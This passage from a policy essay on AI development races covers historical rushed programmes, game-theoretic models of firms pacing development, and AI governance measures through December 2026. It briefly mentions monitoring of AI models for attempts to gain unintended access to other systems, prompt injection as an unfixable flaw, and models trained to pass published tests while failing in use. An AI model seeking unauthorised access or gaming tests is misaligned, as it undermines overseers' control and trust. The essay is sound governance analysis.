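Scharre's own example of skipped tests did not involve a race with a foreign rival. The V-22 Osprey is an American military aircraft with rotors that tilt forward for level flight. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. In April 2000 that airflow caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. If an ordinary deadline can lead developers to skip safety tests, a government that also tells its engineers they are in a race for national survival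 is adding to pressure that already causes such lapses.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

The United States has twice hurried to match a rival programme that turned out much smaller than it feared. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the programme remained small. The Allies did not know this. In November 1944, American investigators from the Alsos mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists had not yet built even a working reactor.

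Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the Manhattan Project around the end of 1944 because its original purpose had gone. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then they were not racing anyone to build it. The war with Japan gave the government a different reason to hurry, and that called for a new judgement about which risks were worth taking.

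After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his 1960 election campaign. Satellite photographs then showed how few missiles there were, and in September 1961 an official estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, when the real number was four.

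To save time, the Air Force built its first missiles and their bases while still testing the design, a method it called concurrency. Engineers then had to correct faults in missiles already on duty. The Soviet force was smaller than the Air Force believed, which makes concurrency harder to defend.

The United States kept building missiles after it corrected the estimate, and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, which now really was far behind, expanded its own force. It did so partly in response to the American build-up and partly because it had retreated in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Around 1970 it overtook the American total, as the United States had wrongly believed it had in the late 1950s.

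## What would make fixing first the better choice?

A developer that wants to stop and fix its system may still hurry because it expects its rivals to press ahead. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety knowledge allows. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require.

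### Restraint without a regulator

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm can change its development speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as both firms' capabilities stay within the level that safety knowledge can handle. Once either firm exceeds that level, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end all their profits.

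A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's rises. If both firms race, profit grows at α − β. If both pace themselves at speed g, profit grows at only g(α − β). In the simplest version of the model, the hazard, or rate of disaster, is constant above the safety level. Both firms then do better by pacing if the hazard is greater than the growth they give up, (1 − g)(α − β).

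Suppose, using invented values, that g is 0.5, α is 0.6 a year and β is 0.4. Profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both pace, so racing adds 10 percentage points of growth. If the hazard is below 10% a year, both firms find racing worth the danger, and neither would keep to a slower pace permanently. If it is above 10%, both would rather pace.

Above that cutoff, pacing is also an equilibrium, so neither firm gains by abandoning it. But racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes (1 − g)α, which is 30% a year in the example. The second cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up growth without getting any restraint from its rival. Between 10% and 30%, the firms may therefore race even though both would prefer to pace, much like the governments in the stag hunt. Above 30%, a firm that is ahead would slow down for a while even if its rival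 kept racing.

A leader can start the pacing by holding its capability at the safety level until its rival catches up, after which the two advance together. It does this only if its rival will then slow down too, and only if it can start early enough. If its capability is already far above the safety level, waiting for safety knowledge to catch up means giving up so much growth, at so much risk, that it prefers to keep racing.

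Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that pace then give up less growth. If g rose to 0.75 in the example, the two cutoffs would fall to 5% and 15%. But a repair that lowers the hazard itself can lead the firms to switch from pacing to racing, which is another form of risk compensation.

The model has only two firms, and both know exactly how dangerous their technology is. Real developers disagree widely about the danger. If one firm believes the hazard is 5% a year and the other 20%, the first has no reason to pace. The model may also understate how much restraint is possible, because its firms care only about their own profits after a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about harm to society.

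### Why hidden progress weakens restraint

Pacing lasts because each firm knows that if it speeds up, the other will too. That threat is weaker when a firm can hide that it has sped up. AI companies often use a model internally before they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a capability and revealing it. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that its rival can no longer erase.

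With the values above, and future profits discounted at 30% a year, their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing still holds:

| Hazard per year | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 12% | 6 months |
| 15% | 15 months |
| 20% | almost 3 years |
| 30% or more | any delay |

The more dangerous the technology, the more secrecy there can be before firms abandon restraint. Based on these numbers, which are only an illustration, openness seems to matter most when the danger is moderate and firms are least sure that slowing down is worthwhile.

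In the Armstrong model, by contrast, openness makes a race between bitter rivals more dangerous. The results differ because teams in this model choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other afterwards. Openness about capabilities is more likely to help if companies can see a rival speeding up and have time to respond.

An embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside a company, could shorten the delay. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. But the evaluator would have to tell rivals or the public roughly how capable the company's unreleased models were. An evaluator who reports only to the company's managers may find flaws but would not reassure competitors.

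### What a common rule might achieve

Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint, partly because the labs in his model choose one pace at the start and keep to it. He models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. A disaster at any lab ruins all three. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

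Three racing labs finish the period in 18 months. They would take 69 months if a rule held them all to the same pace, chosen to maximise their combined payoff. The table compares these two cases with weaker kinds of restraint.

| Arrangement | Computing power each lab spends on capability research | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab almost stops | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for the others | 57% |
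| All race, but each must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| Common rule that delays completion by at most a year | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 5.8% |

The common rule in the last row is close to a complete halt. The labs still finish because the model assumes that their total computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount. Few governments would impose such a rule. With the more plausible limit of one year's delay, the probability of disaster is still 47%.

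Racing labs deploy so much sooner because each requires a much larger safety benefit before it will wait. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, whereas a racing lab requires a reduction of at least 8.3 points. Most of this difference comes from the contest for the prize, and the rest from the hazard externality.

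In the model, requiring labs to devote a quarter of their computing power to safety helps less than might be expected, because racing labs already devote 5% and respond to the requirement by moving computing power from customers to capability research. If the requirement came with a common limit on speed, the probability of disaster would fall to 4.1%. The model probably exaggerates how much racing labs would offset the requirement, because revenue from customers doesn't affect their choices in the model, while real companies need that revenue.

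All these figures depend on inputs assumed in a single-author working paper. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. If he starts from a 25% danger instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

The comparison between arrangements is more useful than any single percentage. In the main case, when one lab almost stops, danger falls only about 27% as much as it would if the same restraint bound all three labs. The other two slow down somewhat, but much less than the first.

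### Rules that bind every competitor

Under the earlier rule for a single flaw, deploying now is the better choice when the risk d is below e(p₁ − p₀)/p₁, where e is enmity and p₁ and p₀ are the chances of winning by deploying now and by fixing the flaw first. A remedy can favor fixing first by changing one of these terms, making the developer bear more of the harm, or correcting its estimate of the danger.

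A binding common rule would reduce p₁ − p₀. If every developer has to fix the same flaw before release, a developer that fixes it loses little ground to the others, so it has little reason to accept any risk from the flaw. A company whose repair takes longer than its rivals' would still fall behind, but it could not catch up by skipping the repair.

Gan notes that even when all other labs comply with the rule, a lab that secretly speeds up improves its odds just as it would without the rule. Inspectors would therefore need access to computing centres and unreleased models. The rule may also not cover foreign companies, in which case it removes only the pressure from domestic rivals.

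The rule is also hard to write because officials must decide which flaws justify a delay. A rule that delayed release for every flaw would hold back useful products for little benefit. Some flaws, such as prompt injection, have no complete fix, so a rule cannot require one. It could still forbid dangerous uses, such as letting an AI agent that reads strangers' emails make payments without confirmation.

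Critics of government intervention warn that it could mainly protect the companies that already lead the market. If the companies wrote a common rule themselves, it might break competition law. Gan argues that regulators should distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but he does not claim that agreements on safety and pace are always harmless.

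A rule between countries also has to seem fair to those that are behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A limit on AI that applied only after the United States had secured its lead would invite the same objection from China.

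### Liability and penalties

Liability reduces the hazard externality by making the developer pay for more of the harm a disaster does to others. Unlike a rule about particular flaws, it lets the developer decide which repairs are worth making, and the developer usually knows the system best.

Legal liability works poorly for the largest disasters. Suppose a flaw could cause $500 billion of damage and the company is worth $50 billion. A court could take everything the company has and still recover only a tenth of the loss, so the company has no financial reason to consider the rest. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the gap, but insurers have little experience from which to price such a risk. Victims may also struggle to prove which system harmed them, and a lawsuit that ends years later does little to deter a company afraid of losing its lead this month.

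Penalties can act sooner. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) extends the simulated race in which developers copy whoever is doing better. It adds developers who always take precautions and slow down any rival that skipped precautions in the previous round, for instance by reporting it or refusing to work with it. Punishing a rival also slows the developer that does it.

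If the penalty is strong enough to stop the unsafe rival completely, and the prize is large, safe behaviour spreads wherever all the developers would be better off safe. It spreads even though the punisher stops too, because safe developers still do well against each other. When the risk is lower, the same penalties slow developers who would all have gained from moving faster, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. They also test rewards that help safe developers work faster, and find that these avoid the problem.

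The simulation includes only the developers' own gains and leaves out bystanders' losses, so a penalty that looks like over-regulation to developers may still be worthwhile for bystanders.

### Audits, incident reports and buyers' tests

An independent audit corrects estimates of d, which helps when a developer has misjudged a flaw, as the Navy may have done with the W88. A trustworthy audit of a rival could also remove the excuse that someone more careless would otherwise win first, or it could show that the excuse is valid.

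An audit helps much less when a developer has measured a flaw correctly and accepted it. In that case, the auditor must be able to hold back the release or report to someone who can. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors may also favour lenient ones. The Drell panel found a similar weakness in reviews of nuclear weapons.

When incident reports are compulsory, every developer can learn about flaws that its own system may share. Customers are also more likely to learn of a flaw, so a company that deploys with one risks losing business. But most reports come after something has gone wrong. A company that monitors its systems carefully will also report more incidents than one that barely looks, so it will appear more dangerous unless regulators require monitoring too. Publicity doesn't guarantee a repair either, as the DC-10's cargo door showed.

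Large buyers can make rushing less profitable by refusing products that fail a safety test. This lowers p₁, the chance of winning with the flawed version. In the original example, p₁ is 0.5, p₀ is 0.3 and e is 0.5, so the developer tolerates a risk of up to 20%. If these refusals reduced p₁ to 0.35, the limit would fall to about 7%.

Governments are large buyers and can require safety tests without a new law, but they may be in a hurry themselves. The Pentagon, for example, wants new models within 30 days of release. Companies can also train specifically for a published test, so a model may pass it and still fail in use. And buyers have little reason to test for harm to other people.

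### Sharing the prize

Profit-sharing lowers e, because losing matters less to a company that will benefit somewhat from the winner's success. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI developers would promise to donate much of any extraordinarily large profit to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, adds this promise to the Armstrong model.

If firms pledge a share τ of the prize, and they regard the donations as a fraction w as bad as a disaster, enmity falls to

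e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

Suppose enmity (e) starts at 1, firms pledge half the prize to good causes, and w is 0.2, so they value those causes almost as much as their own profits. Enmity then falls to about 0.56. A leader whose lead is publicly known to be 0.3 could raise its safety level from 0.30 to 0.54 without being overtaken. Under the rule for a single flaw, with p₁ at 0.5 and p₀ at 0.3, the tolerated risk would fall from 40% to 22%.

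The pledge costs each firm a tenth of what a safe outcome is worth to it, but makes safe outcomes more likely. Bova, Müller and Harack find that firms often gain overall, especially when the race is most dangerous. Even after everyone knows which firm is leading, firms seldom want to withdraw from the pledge.

Each firm would still prefer its rivals to sign while it stayed out. The clause could prevent this by taking effect only once every competitor had signed, but then any one firm could block it, and a new company could still enter the race later without signing. Making the winner pay would be harder, because a company that had built the most powerful technology in history might be able to obstruct the courts meant to enforce its promise. The scheme also doesn't address ambitions that can't be measured in money, such as a government's wish not to live under a rival's power.

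### Sharing technology with a rival

A competitor can make flaws easier for everyone to fix by sharing a safety method. Sharing also serves its own interests, because a rival's disaster may harm it too, and it has less reason to hurry when its rival is safer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, which examines when the United States gave nuclear safety assistance to the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and when such efforts failed.

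Ding found that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides both matter when rivals share safety technology. A simple idea is easy to pass on. For example, American officials spoke publicly about permissive action links in 1962, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to lock its own weapons. With more complex systems, engineers from both countries have to work closely together and each side risks exposing secrets about its weapons, so sharing requires far more trust than rivals usually have.

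The same distinction probably applies to AI. A company can describe a new kind of prompt injection to its competitors in a page or two, but it may be unable to share a system that monitors a model during training without revealing how it trains its models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* applies Ding's lesson to proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". Sharing these links would raise the same problem if they had to be built deep into a rival's system.

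In a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the leader shares its discoveries and the laggard shows restraint in return. Cash payments can fail because the leader keeps moving further ahead and eventually has no reason to go on paying. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a lasting reason to go on sharing.

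When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three behind, the leader no longer thinks it worth sharing anything. The bargain can sometimes work without perfect monitoring, because a laggard that could do research in secret may still choose not to if the final breakthrough is far off and accidents would do serious harm.

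Their real-world model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. The treaty is only part of the reason, since many of the countries that could build weapons but haven't are protected by a nuclear-armed ally. Some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. The bargain would be harder to copy for AI, because the same general model can write business software and plan a cyberattack, so inspectors could not easily tell permitted technology from forbidden technology.

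Gan considers a more radical kind of sharing, in which every lab publishes its capability discoveries immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, publication would be slower and less complete, and it would also give foreign rivals and criminals access to the discoveries.

### The measures in place by December 2026

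The broadest American agreement covers audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and use, including for attempts to gain unintended access to other systems
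- an internal team that checks the monitoring and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs

The board committee matters most for known flaws, because it could insist on a repair that managers wanted to postpone. But its members owe their loyalty to one company, and the published terms don't require them to delay a release until the repair is finished. The accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

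The accord doesn't limit speed, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in his model, though its audits might make each system safer. It also doesn't require the companies to publish the audit results, and a company that cannot see its rivals' results gets little of the reassurance that could help sustain pacing.

The government has since added deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. They also committed to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee reviewing compliance by then. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these deadlines, but not yet whether the controls work.

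The embedded evaluators promised in September could go further than a periodic audit. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic made the commitment first and that OpenAI said it would match it. An evaluator who sees unreleased models every day is well placed to notice a known flaw that the company plans to ship. Whether this also restrains rivals depends on what the evaluator is allowed to publish.

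The US government may also make more use of liability. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and a new federal task force is considering how existing liability law applies to them. According to Crowell & Moring, the task force is due to report within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by about the start of February 2027. Baker Botts reports that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has promised strict enforcement but also warned against companies using safety concerns to win regulations that keep out competitors.

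The European Union has the strongest powers over the release of a flawed model. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company might treat a fine as a cost of winning, but a recall would take away the head start it gained by skipping the repair. The power covers only the European market, and its effect will depend on whether officials will use it against a popular product. The EU has postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028.

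American state laws focus on disclosure. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a violation in California and $3 million for repeated violations in New York. Those sums are tiny compared with a leading AI company's revenue, so any pressure to fix a flaw will come mainly from how customers, investors and courts respond to the disclosures.

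No binding rule covers both American and Chinese developers. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, according to Axios. Incident reports are like the simpler technologies in Ding's study, because a government can describe what went wrong without revealing how a model works. They could also correct each side's belief that the other is reckless.

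Earlier cooperation on nuclear security shows how fragile such arrangements can be. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a non-profit that now helps keep unofficial talks going. Experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.
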